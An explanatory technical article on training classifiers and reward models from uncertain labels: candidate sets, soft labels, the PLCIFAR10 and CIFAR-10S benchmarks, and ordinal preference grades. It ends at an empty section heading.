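### How other photos settle the answer

A photo with two candidate labels can't show which one is right, but similar photos often can. Suppose one photo has the set {wolf, dog} and a photo of a very similar animal has {wolf, coyote}. If both show the same species, it must be a wolf. Researchers call this **disambiguation**. In Hüllermeier's account, the model and the labels are learned together, because assuming that similar inputs have similar answers makes some choices from the sets more plausible than others.

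This is also why the average can work even though it favours even splits. Averaged over those two photos, its targets are 0.5 for wolf and 0.25 each for dog and coyote, so wolf ranks highest.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *A Regularization Approach for Instance-based Superset Label Learning*, link each training item to its nearest neighbours and look for labels that are similar across strong links. They also reward labels close to certainty, using the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for (1, 0) but 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). This reward is useful when the answer is knowable, but it also pushes the method to choose an answer for a photo that nobody could identify.

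Disambiguation can reinforce an early mistake. Suppose the animal in the forest photo is a dog. The best-candidate loss selects wolf because the untrained model happens to score it highest. Training then raises the wolf score and lowers the dog score, so the loss selects wolf again in the next round. Clear photos of dogs may correct the model, but if it makes the same mistake on most of the similar photos, those mistakes will reinforce one another. Rodemann and colleagues list this accumulation of errors as a source of uncertainty in self-training, where a model labels its own training data.

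*Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (2020) introduced PRODEN, a method that chooses among the candidates gradually. It starts with equal weights for the candidates, then repeatedly resets the weights in proportion to the model's probabilities. The forest photo would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and a penalty of 0.79. Training therefore starts like the average and moves towards the most probable candidate as the model becomes more confident.

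Early mistakes can also affect whole classes. In *Tuning the Right Foundation Models is What you Need*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on 100 classes, the most common of which had up to 150 times as many images as the rarest. Two of the methods use the model's own outputs to estimate how common each class is. Early outputs favour common classes, so the estimates do too, which makes the bias worse. When the imbalance was greatest, these two methods were 59.8% and 68.9% accurate, against 73.4% for the third, which estimates the frequencies from more stable features. But one of the two did best on a ten-class dataset.

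### When the right class can be recovered

A training algorithm can count how often the model's answer falls outside the candidate set, but not how often the model picks a wrong candidate. Cour and colleagues relate the two using the **ambiguity degree**, ε, which is the highest chance, across all kinds of item, that a particular wrong label appears alongside the right one. If ε is 0, every set contains only the right label.

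Suppose ε is 0.6. When the model gives a wrong answer, the chance that the answer has a tick, which hides the mistake, is at most 60%. At least 40% of mistakes are therefore visible as answers outside the set. If 4% of the answers fall outside their sets, the true error rate is at least 4% and at most 4%/0.4, or 10%. In general:

share outside the set ≤ true error rate ≤ share outside the set/(1 − ε)

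The upper limit disappears when ε is 1. Suppose labellers tick both boxes for every wolf and every dog. A model that calls all of these animals wolves never gives an answer outside the set, and neither does a model that calls them all dogs or one that gets every animal right. All three get the same score, so the labels can't be used to pick out the correct one, and adding more photos with the same two ticks won't help. The project would need some photos on which labellers ticked only one of the two boxes.

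The ambiguity degree, ε, is a maximum, so it can be high even when the average is low. Labellers might add "dog" to only 30% of wolf photos but to every dark one, which makes ε equal to 1. Cour and colleagues therefore allow a small share of items, δ, to be left out when calculating ε, and add δ to the upper limit on the error. If dark photos are 5% of the data and ε is 0.2 for the rest, a classifier with 4% of its predictions outside the candidate sets has a true error rate of at most 4%/0.8 + 5%, or 10%.

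A high ambiguity degree, ε, also means that a model needs more data. Seo and Huh present a theorem by Liu and Dietterich that gives a sufficient number of training items whenever ε is below 1. That number is at least 13 times as large when ε is 0.9 as when it is 0. But the theorem is of little use for modern networks. Seo and Huh's networks had about 100,000 adjustable numbers and only about 10,000 training items, too few for the theorem to guarantee anything, yet they learned well. The researchers suggest that training favours simple rules, and that a model needs a complicated rule to fit wrong labels that vary between similar photos.

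If the photo leaves the answer uncertain, a model can do no better than name the most likely class. Cour and colleagues show that this requires the most likely class to be the one that appears in the most sets. Even when that condition holds, minimizing a particular loss may not select that class. They constructed an example with 125 two-label sets for the same input, in which the first label appeared 73 times and the second 72 times, but minimizing their own loss selected the second.

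### When the right class has no tick

If a photo shows a dog but labellers tick only wolf and coyote, all three losses lower the dog score. A few such photos do little harm when the candidate sets for most similar photos include the right class. Otherwise, the wrong answer can score better than the right one.

Suppose labellers give candidate sets for 100 dog photos, leaving "dog" out of 30 sets and including "wolf" in 75. A model that always answers "wolf" gives an answer outside the set 25 times, while a model that correctly answers "dog" does so 30 times, so training would favour the wrong model. If labellers had included "wolf" in only 50 sets, the first model would answer outside the set 50 times, and training would favour the correct model.

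*Learning From Biased Soft Labels* (2023) gives a corresponding condition for sets made from the most likely classes in another model's output. It proves that learning can succeed if the share of sets without the right label and the ambiguity degree add up to less than 1. The sum is 1.05 in the first case above and 0.80 in the second. A project can estimate both figures from items with known answers. It should check each class separately, because labellers may rarely miss wolves but often miss dogs.

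### Random labels and human ticks

Most experiments on images use artificial candidate sets, which researchers make by adding wrong labels to the right ones in an ordinary dataset. One method picks a set at random from all those that contain the right label. Another adds each wrong label independently with a fixed probability.

If "dog" is added to each "wolf" photo independently with probability 0.5, the chance that it appears on all of ten similar photos is about one in a thousand, so disambiguation is easy. But human labellers who see ten similar dark photos may tick "dog" on every one. Cour and colleagues show that, for a given number of extra labels, random ones have the lowest possible ambiguity degree. With ten classes and two extra labels per item, this degree is 2/9, or 0.22. Tests on random sets therefore measure an algorithm's performance in the easiest case.

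He and colleagues' results show that random labels are easy to remove. They used CLIP, a model already trained on images and text, to discard candidates that it ranked in the less likely half of 100 classes. This cut the average set from 20.8 labels to 10.8 and raised one algorithm's accuracy from 14.8% to 82.1%. Such a filter would probably help less with candidates ticked by people, because a labeller's wrong candidates tend to look plausible to a model too.

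Some researchers make the extra labels depend on the item by taking them from the output of a separate network. This is more realistic, but a network's mistakes may not match a person's. Algorithms can also build in the simpler assumption that, once the label is known, the item has no further effect on which candidates appear. *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning* (2025) makes this assumption and notes that it is common. Under it, a sharp photo and a dark photo of a wolf would be equally likely to get an extra tick for "dog", unless the label itself records the doubt.

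### PLCIFAR10

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, collected human candidate sets for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They enlarged each image to 256 × 256 pixels and gave Mechanical Turk workers ten random images at a time. For each image, workers could choose up to six labels that might include the true one. They had to label all ten images and could not use the same label on more than six of them. Ten workers labelled each image.

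Workers received one cent for ten images. At five seconds per image, that is 72 cents an hour, which gave them little reason to consider every class.

The dataset, **PLCIFAR10**, has 502,190 sets containing 712,109 labels, an average of 1.42 per set. At least 58% of the sets must therefore contain a single label. The researchers made two versions for training, each with one set per image:

| Version | How they made each set | Average labels | Coverage |
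|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Every label that any of the ten workers chose | 4.87 | 99.87% |
| Vaguest | The largest set from a single worker | 3.49 | 82.44% |

Neither version keeps the number of workers who chose each label. If nine workers tick "cat" and one ticks "dog", the Aggregate set is {cat, dog}, the same as if the numbers were reversed. A real project would have little reason to discard those counts, so the benchmark tests how well algorithms learn from sets alone, not how best to use ten workers' answers.

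### Simple and complex algorithms

Wang and colleagues compared 27 algorithms on PLCIFAR10 and nine older datasets. The table shows the accuracy of seven of them on test images with ordinary labels, using two standard types of image network, ResNet and DenseNet. Bold marks the best result in each column among all the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Approach | Aggregate, ResNet | Vaguest, ResNet | Aggregate, DenseNet | Vaguest, DenseNet |
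|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | Gradual weighting | **86.0%** | 75.0% | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| CC | Summed probability | 80.7% | 71.8% | 78.3% | 68.8% |
| ABS-GCE | Average of a penalty with an upper limit | 74.2% | 75.2% | 72.5% | **73.3%** |
| ABLE | Complex, also compares images with one another | 85.9% | 75.5% | **81.4%** | 71.7% |
| DIRK | Complex, uses a second model as a teacher | 85.9% | **80.3%** | 77.7% | 70.5% |
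| FREDIS | Designed for missing labels | 85.0% | 74.6% | 81.3% | 71.4% |
| ALIM | Designed for missing labels | 63.5% | 65.5% | 56.6% | 61.9% |

A different algorithm came first in each column. PRODEN, one of the oldest and simplest, was within a percentage point of the best in three of them. DIRK had a clear lead on Vaguest with ResNet but lost it with DenseNet. One simple method never exceeded 10% accuracy on the Aggregate sets, which is what random guessing would achieve. Some complex algorithms needed much more time and memory, and the researchers left one out of the image tests for that reason.

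Most algorithms did better with the Aggregate sets, although these contain more wrong labels. This is probably because the Vaguest sets omit the right label for more than one image in six. FREDIS and ALIM are designed for missing labels, but neither beat PRODEN on the Vaguest sets. The two versions also differ in other ways, because Aggregate combines ten people's answers. Still, the result suggests that labellers should tick a class when in doubt, as long as the extra ticks vary between similar items.

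The choice of algorithm may matter less when developers start from a pre-trained model. He et al. found that the gap between two algorithms on 100 classes shrank from 29.3 percentage points to 0.4 when they adapted CLIP instead of training a network from scratch. But all their candidate sets were artificial, and one of the seven algorithms in that test still failed badly.

### Choosing settings without known answers

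Developers try several settings for an algorithm, such as how fast it learns, and keep the ones that do best on data held back from training. Wang and colleagues point out that most papers use held-back items with known answers, although partial-label learning is meant for projects that have none. In a trial on PLCIFAR10, many algorithms improved more when the researchers trained on those items than when they used them to choose settings. Differences in procedure may explain why two papers ranked the same algorithms differently on the same two datasets and with the same type of network.

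The researchers tested two measures that need only candidate sets. The **covering rate** is the share of held-back items for which the model's answer is in the set. If every wrong label has the same chance c of being ticked, the covering rate equals accuracy + c × (1 − accuracy). A model with 80% accuracy then has a covering rate of 88% when c is 0.4, and the more accurate of two models always has the higher rate. Human labellers tick some wrong labels more often than others, so this rule doesn't hold for their candidate sets. If they often add "dog" to wolf photos but never "fox", a model that mistakes wolves for dogs will have a higher covering rate than one that mistakes them for foxes equally often.

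The other measure, **approximated accuracy**, also uses the model's confidence. It would count the prediction for the forest photo as 0.60/0.80, or 0.75 of a correct answer, while the covering rate would count it as 1. Approximated accuracy can be accurate in theory, but only if the model's probabilities are good.

Covering rate, the simpler measure, worked better than approximated accuracy on PLCIFAR10. On the Vaguest sets with ResNet, PRODEN reached 75.0% when the researchers chose its settings by covering rate and 68.5% when they used approximated accuracy. Choosing settings with the true labels gave 74.8%, or 76.9% if they could also stop training at the best moment. A project can therefore tune a model reasonably well without true labels, but it still needs some to measure the model's accuracy.

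### Newer results with human sets

Few later studies have used human candidate sets. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) repeats the benchmark's conclusion that researchers often underestimate early, simple algorithms. But *Mitigating Instance Entanglement in Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (2026) reports that CAD, a new method for candidate sets that depend on the item, beat DIRK and ABLE on PLCIFAR10. Adding CAD to DIRK raised accuracy by 1.99 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.58 on CIFAR-100. Complex methods may therefore still bring gains, but PLCIFAR10 is one dataset of small, mostly clear images, so results on it may not carry over to other datasets.

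Pavlovic and colleagues kept the information that the PLCIFAR10 versions discard. They divided each labeller's vote equally among the digits marked "yes" or "unsure", then averaged the votes for each image. In a second version, "unsure" counted half as much as "yes". They trained three small networks on each version and on the most popular label alone. On the MNIST images that had divided labellers, LeNet improved the most. Its accuracy was 69.8% with the most popular label, 74.7% with equal weights and 73.7% with the reduced weight for "unsure". Equal weights were better than reduced ones for two of the networks and worse for the third, always by less than two percentage points. Distinguishing "unsure" from "yes" therefore made little difference to accuracy, at least with about six labellers per image.

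## Training on soft labels and graded ratings

Cross-entropy already accepts a probability for every class, so soft labels don't need a special loss. Suppose the label for the forest photo is the labeller's belief, (0.55, 0.35, 0.10, 0) for wolf, dog, coyote and fox, and the model predicts (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05).

As with candidate sets, each training step changes a class's score in proportion to the target minus the prediction.

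| Label | Wolf | Dog | Coyote | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label, "wolf" | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| {wolf, dog}, summed probability | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Soft label | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The hard label raises the wolf score, although the model already gives wolf a higher probability than the labeller did. The soft label lowers the wolf score slightly and raises the dog score. If the model trained on this photo alone, its probability for wolf would approach 1 with the hard label and the labeller's probability with the soft one.

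A model can learn the same probabilities from hard labels if the labels vary between passes through the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels with a method that draws a new hard label from the crowd distribution on each pass. With the probabilities above, the photo would count as a wolf in 55% of the passes, a dog in 35% and a coyote in 10%. The average change in each score is the same as with the soft label, but individual steps differ widely. When the draw is "coyote", the coyote score rises by 0.85 and the wolf score falls by 0.60. A project that has stored individual votes can therefore train on them without first turning them into a soft label.

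### CIFAR-10S

CIFAR-10S contains stated probabilities that Collins and colleagues collected from 248 people for 1,000 images. Each person saw 27 images, two of them repeats. For each image, they entered the most probable class with a percentage, and could add a second class with its own percentage. They also ticked every class that the image definitely did not show. The form accepted percentages for at most two classes because, for about 77% of the images in CIFAR-10H, the crowd's votes fell on only two.

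The two percentages a labeller gives rarely add up to 100%, so the researchers had to decide how to divide the remainder among the other eight classes. With only four classes, for example, a labeller who gives wolf 55% and dog 35% leaves 10% for coyote and fox. One method divides the remainder equally among all the other classes, so coyote and fox get 5% each. The second method, which they call "clamp", divides it only among classes the labeller has not ruled out. If the labeller has ruled out fox, coyote gets the whole 10%, and the label matches the labeller's belief exactly.

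The clamp method also changes some answers that already add up to 100. If a labeller types 60 for wolf and 40 for dog but does not rule out coyote, the method reserves a share for coyote, which the researchers set at 10% after trying several values on separate data. The rule treats an empty box as meaning the class is possible, but people often leave boxes empty because they have stopped reading the list. A labeller who loses patience after ruling out three classes will therefore look more uncertain than one who rules out all eight.

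The researchers trained three kinds of image network on about 7,000 images. They varied the labels of only 900 of these and kept the ordinary hard labels for the rest. They compared the networks' predictions for 3,000 other images with the CIFAR-10H votes. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and lower is better in both columns.

| Labels for the 900 images | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
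|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.026 ± 0.18 | 0.277 |
| Equal probability for every class | 1.599 ± 0.13 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10H, average of about 51 votes | 1.325 ± 0.07 | 0.201 |
| CIFAR-10S, average of about 6 answers | 1.369 ± 0.07 | 0.203 |

Six detailed answers did about as well as 51 votes. But equal probabilities, which contain no information about the image, produced about two thirds of the improvement in cross-entropy from hard labels to CIFAR-10S and all of the improvement in calibration (second row). Most of the 900 images were hard to recognise, so much of the benefit came from no longer training the model to be certain about them.

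Both datasets gave better results when the model was trained on one randomly chosen person's label at a time instead of the average. Cross-entropy was then 1.281 for CIFAR-10S and 1.293 for CIFAR-10H, a difference well within the margin of error. CIFAR-10S had a clearer advantage when each image had only one labeller. The loss on test images slightly altered to mislead the model was 12.6 with CIFAR-10S labels and 19.2 with single votes.

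A detailed answer took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a vote. Six answers therefore take about 192 seconds and 51 votes about 92, or 533 and 255 hours respectively for 10,000 images. The vote time leaves out the training that CIFAR-10H labellers received, but adding it is unlikely to close the gap. Collins and colleagues accept that their method has no clear advantage once labelling time is counted. It makes more sense when labellers are scarce, for example when a hospital has six radiologists and cannot find 51.

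Label smoothing, which needs no labeller time, performed about as well as training on CIFAR-10S. Its cross-entropy was 1.368 ± 0.19, not clearly worse than 1.281, and its calibration error was slightly lower (0.175 against 0.184). It had an advantage in this test because it softened the labels of all the training images, not just 900. On 100 test images with CIFAR-10S labels, however, its cross-entropy was 2.67, compared with 2.36 for training on CIFAR-10S. This fits the paper's objection that smoothing gives "ship" and "dog" the same probability for a picture of a deer.

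### Percentages against two plain labels

To test whether the percentages themselves helped, the researchers replaced them with equal weights on each labeller's two most probable classes, as if the person had only ticked two boxes. All the rows below use about six labellers per image, with one person's label at a time.

| Information in the label | Estimated time per image | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
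|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable class, with percentage | 76.8 s | 1.320 ± 0.08 | 0.187 |
| Two most probable classes, no percentages | 76.8 s | 1.300 ± 0.06 | 0.180 |
| Two most probable classes, with percentages | 153.6 s | 1.287 ± 0.10 | 0.180 |
| The same, plus classes ruled out | 192.0 s | 1.281 ± 0.06 | 0.184 |

Collins and colleagues conclude that the relative probabilities make the labels more effective. The full CIFAR-10S labels have a lower cross-entropy than the two plain labels, 1.281 against 1.300, but the difference of 0.019 is less than a third of the margin of error on either figure. Calibration was slightly worse with the full labels.

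The comparison also changes two things at once, because the full labels add both the percentages and the classes that people ruled out. The third row adds only the percentages, which lowered cross-entropy by 0.013 and left the calibration error at 0.180. On the 100 images with CIFAR-10S labels, the percentages lowered cross-entropy from 2.448 to 2.437. The ruled-out classes, which people marked with tick boxes, accounted for most of the gain, lowering it further to 2.355. Even this gain is within the margin of error, and the test labels used the same clamp method, which favours models trained on clamped labels.

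Percentages might still help a little. The margins of error include differences between the three networks, which affect every kind of label, so comparing the labels within each network might detect a smaller effect. Percentages also helped slightly on the altered images, again within the margin of error. But the experiment gives no firm evidence that percentages improved the model, and the researchers estimate that collecting them doubled the labelling time. A project could use the same time to have twice as many labellers each tick two classes.

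The times in the table are rough because the researchers knew only the total of 32 seconds and divided it equally among five inputs. They also never asked anyone to tick two classes without giving percentages. Having to type a number may make people think harder about which class comes second, so real ticks could be worse than the simulated ones.

### Separating softness from corrected mistakes

Collecting several new labels per item also corrects some old mistakes. For example, a handwritten "7" may look like a "1" to almost everybody except its writer. A model trained on the new soft labels will do better on such digits, but a model trained on the new majority labels would do just as well.

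Pavlovic and colleagues designed their study of digits to separate these effects. Each of the 480 labellers, recruited in the United States, France and Germany, saw about 70 images and answered yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits. Just over half of the approximately 5,500 images came from MNIST. The rest came from Ambiguous-MNIST, in which a neural network blends two digits and another model supplies the label probabilities. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the blended ones.

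The researchers trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The table gives the change in accuracy at each step, in percentage points, as a range over the three networks. Accuracy here means agreement with the new majority.

| Test images | From original to new majority label | From new majority to soft label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, labellers unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
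| MNIST, labellers divided | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Blended, labellers unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Blended, labellers divided | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting the labels made little difference on MNIST, where few were wrong, but it was the main source of improvement on blended images that every labeller read the same way. Soft labels gave a further gain in every row. On MNIST this gain was small compared with the variation between training runs, except for the two larger networks on images the labellers disagreed about.

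Soft labels had a larger effect on the model's probabilities. For LeNet, the strongest of the three networks, the KL divergence from the labellers' answers on divided MNIST images was 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with soft ones. On the divided blended images it fell from 0.91 to 0.48. This measure favours soft labels, since it compares the model's predictions with the same kind of label, but a large gain on new images still shows that the model learned which digits people find doubtful. With soft labels, LeNet's confidence in MNIST images also correlated more strongly with the share of labellers who used "unsure" (−0.70 instead of −0.47).

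The model-made probabilities were a poor substitute for human ones. On divided blended images, LeNet trained on model-made labels reached 88% accuracy when tested against model-made labels, but only 56% against the human majority.

Counting "unsure" as a full yes or as half a yes gave similar results. If a labeller says yes to 4 and unsure to 9, the first weighting gives each digit 0.5, and the second gives 0.67 to 4 and 0.33 to 9. On divided images, the choice changed accuracy by less than two percentage points and the KL divergence by at most about 0.01.

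The two versions performed so similarly because their labels are nearly the same. A labeller who marks a single digit, or says "unsure" to both 4 and 9, produces the same distribution in either version. Ranking the images by label entropy gave almost identical orders for the two versions, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.996. "Unsure" therefore helped by giving labellers another way to include a digit, and its exact weight hardly mattered. The experiment used simple digits and small networks, so results might differ on a task with more kinds of doubt.

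### Closer agreement, but sometimes fewer correct answers

Several studies have found that training on soft labels brings a model's predictions closer to its labellers' judgements, with mixed effects on accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of existing image and text models, using either the crowd's distribution of labels or its most popular class as the training target.

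| Dataset | Labels per item | KL divergence, hard | KL divergence, soft | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous CIFAR-10H images | About 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness of text | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Soft labels lowered the divergence on all three datasets and significantly raised accuracy on one. The paper gives an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but that figure is for the image dataset alone. The reductions on the two text datasets were 13% and 16%, so the average is about 20%. Even with soft labels, the models' uncertainty followed people's only loosely, with a correlation of 0.28 to 0.49 between the entropy of the predictions and that of the votes.

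*Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin, 2026) shows a possible loss of accuracy in a study of 715 pages from 171 medieval Hebrew manuscripts. Each of the 14 classes combines a regional style with a square, semi-square or cursive way of writing. An expert had scored how closely each script resembled each style, and the researchers turned these scores into soft labels. They tested the models only on manuscripts outside the training data. "Distance from expert" is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence.

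| Training | Correct pages | Distance from expert | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 54.1% | 0.290 | 0.163 |
| Soft labels, cross-entropy | 50.9% | 0.253 | 0.094 |
| Soft labels, squared error | 51.9% | 0.256 | 0.052 |
| Label smoothing | 52.0% | 0.300 | 0.092 |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the expert's and made the model less overconfident. Label smoothing also reduced overconfidence but did not bring the predictions closer to the expert's, since it contains no information about which scripts resemble each other. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. But when the researchers repeated the training, all four runs with soft labels and a cross-entropy or equivalent loss were less accurate than all three runs with hard labels, by 2.5 points on average. A split this complete would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

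The possible loss was much larger on 97 pages for which the expert had divided the scores between several classes. Training on hard labels gave 44% accuracy on these pages, and training on soft labels gave between 24% and 28%. But the pages come from only 16 manuscripts, and the results differed for only five of them, which is too few for any test to confirm the loss.

Part of the loss of accuracy may come from the way the researchers built the soft labels. The expert scored only "square" and "cursive", and the researchers gave the semi-square class twice the smaller score. An expert judgement of 60% square and 40% cursive thus becomes 80% semi-square and 20% square, even if the page's hard label is "square". On 115 of the 690 pages with usable soft labels, the most probable class was not the hard label. A model that learned those soft labels perfectly would therefore get a sixth of these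 pages wrong when scored against the hard labels. Singh and colleagues took their hard labels from the top class of the soft labels, so this conflict could not arise in their data. A project that has both kinds of label should check how often they disagree before attributing a loss of accuracy to soft labels.

Naryzhnyi and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which makes a trained model less confident by dividing its scores by a single number. On small pieces of a page, it corrected confidence better than soft labels did, reducing the calibration error from 0.444 to 0.064. It brought no significant improvement on whole pages. Developers who only want a less overconfident model can try it before paying for new labels, provided they test it on the unit they will use, such as pieces of a page or whole pages.

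How a project converts votes into probabilities also matters. If three people say wolf and two say dog, the plain shares are (0.60, 0.40, 0, 0). Another common method, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each count before taking shares, which gives about (0.68, 0.25, 0.03, 0.03). Other methods estimate how reliable each labeller is. *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022) compared such methods on four language tasks, testing each model on data from a different source than its training data. The softmax worked well on the two tasks with little training data and badly on toxic comments. Combining the distributions from several methods gave the most consistent results. Soft labels beat the reference hard labels on the two small tasks, but the reference labels alone did best at identifying parts of speech.

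### "Slightly better" as a probability

Chatbot developers ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt. They use the answers to train a **reward model**, which scores responses and guides the chatbot's training. On many forms, people also rate how much better the preferred response is, so each comparison comes with an ordinal grade.

The usual reward model turns scores into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula. If response A has the score r_A and response B has r_B, then:

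chance that a person prefers A = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1.10 gives 75%, and a gap of 2.94 gives 95%. Developers fit the scores so that the model assigns a high probability to the preferences people expressed, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The penalty for each comparison is the cross-entropy.

If a labeller prefers A and the form records only that, the target is a hard label of 1. Training then widens the gap between the scores for A and B without limit, however small the labeller thought the difference was. If "slightly better" instead becomes a soft label of 0.75, the penalty is lowest at a gap of 1.10, so training would narrow a gap of 2, which means an 88% chance for A. A tie becomes a target of 0.5, which draws the two scores together.

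In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed this loss because existing practice wasted information. They pointed out that the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the others.

To give the number 0.75 a basis, Liu and colleagues suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This defines the grade, but labellers then have to estimate how many people would prefer the response instead of judging how much better it is. If everybody finds A slightly clearer than B, 100% of people prefer A, so labellers should choose the top grade under the proposed instruction, although most would naturally say "slightly better". The instruction also relies on labellers being able to predict how others will answer.

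Their theory assumes that the grades, averaged over labellers, equal the share of people who prefer A. If that holds, finer grades are never worse than a forced choice, because each label is less random. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A label of 0 or 1 has a typical error of 0.40. Adding a tie at 0.5 can reduce the error to 0.24, and using five evenly spaced grades can reduce it to 0.10.

The experiments used simulated grades instead of grades from people, so they tested what would happen if labellers met this assumption. The researchers used a large reward model to calculate a probability for each comparison, then drew labels on scales of two, three or five grades, so that the labels matched the probability on average. They trained two small language models as reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons.

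| Labels | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two grades | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a third grade for ties. Going from three grades to exact probabilities added less than two points, even though the probabilities contained no human error. On comparisons like those in the training data, the four kinds of label differed by at most half a point.

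The simulation put the two-grade labels at a disadvantage by drawing them at random. If the large model gave A an 80% chance of being better, the simulation labelled B the winner one time in five. A person who thinks A is better would rarely choose B, so real forced choices may be less noisy when labellers share the same view. The simulation of candidate sets had the same weakness because it also drew hard labels at random.

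A project with several labellers per comparison can calculate the target probability from their votes instead of choosing it. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes using the share of votes as the target, so that seven votes out of ten for A give 0.70, or deriving the target from another model's scores. Vote shares are precise only with many labellers, however, and most preference datasets have few for each pair.

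### Letting the data set the thresholds

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose such numbers by intuition. They describe three methods in use, with typical values:

| Method | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Extra gap between the scores | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
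| Weight of the comparison in the loss | 3 | 2 | 1 | – |

The labels provide no basis for counting "significantly better" three times as much as "slightly better". Developers also have to choose the values again whenever the grades on the form change.

Their alternative treats the grades as steps on a scale and learns where each step begins. Suppose "slightly better" starts at a score gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "significantly better" at 3. The labeller perceives the true gap with some random error and picks the matching grade. If the true gap is 1, the chance of "significantly better" is 12%, "better" 26% and "slightly better" 24%, with 38% left for a tie or a preference for the other response. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the grades people gave as probable as possible. The thresholds need a small penalty to keep them from growing, since otherwise doubling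 every score and threshold can keep lowering the loss.

The researchers trained three language models of seven or eight billion parameters on two datasets of human grades, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested each on two benchmarks. The best version of their learned-threshold method, which uses the same thresholds for both responses, beat fixed target probabilities in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by about four percentage points on average. The other two rival methods were stronger. Against the best of the three rivals in each comparison, learned thresholds won seven of 12, with an average lead of only 0.2 points. The results are fairly strong evidence against hand-picked probabilities, but no method was best in every comparison.

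Nearly all these comparisons are between ways of using grades. The exception, run on one model and one dataset, compared learned thresholds with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which ignores the grades. With learned thresholds, the number of errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282. The average size of the wrong gaps fell by 87%, but some of that may only reflect smaller scores overall, because the penalty discourages large thresholds.

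Learned thresholds were clearly better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 new comparisons with seven possible grades, the model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one step 73% of the time. The best results from models trained with the older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, were 16% and 49%.

Another test suggests that the exact position of each grade matters little. Even when the researchers moved every label by one step, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing more than a quarter of the labels at random did more harm. A reward model can therefore still be accurate when labellers all say "better" too readily, as long as their grades follow the order of the responses.

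*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each possible rating of a response on an ordered scale, instead of a single score. The model can therefore represent uncertainty about how good the response is.

With learned thresholds, developers do not have to decide that "slightly better" means 75%. However, the method of Afsharrad and colleagues uses one set of thresholds for all labellers, and people use the same grades differently. If the dataset records who gave each grade, developers could fit separate thresholds for labellers who have graded enough pairs.

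## Evaluating models against uncertain labels

Training on soft labels often brings a model's probabilities closer to people's judgements without making more of its answers correct. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the test labels and how developers compare the model's output with them.

Suppose two models classify the forest photo. Model A assigns nearly all its probability to wolf, and model B splits its probability between wolf and dog.

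| | Wolf | Dog | Coyote | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The labeller's belief is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10, 0), as before. The test data may record it as a hard label, a candidate set or a soft label.

| Test label | Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wolf" | Is the model's top answer correct? | Yes | No | A |
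| {wolf, dog} | Is the model's top answer in the set? | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| (0.55, 0.35, 0.10, 0) | KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.08 | B |

A is better for someone who only wants the name of the animal, because it picks the class that the labeller thought most likely. But if the probabilities will be used to decide which photos a zoologist should check, B is better, because A gives its class a probability of 90% on a photo where the labeller was only 55% sure.

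### Large sets and few votes

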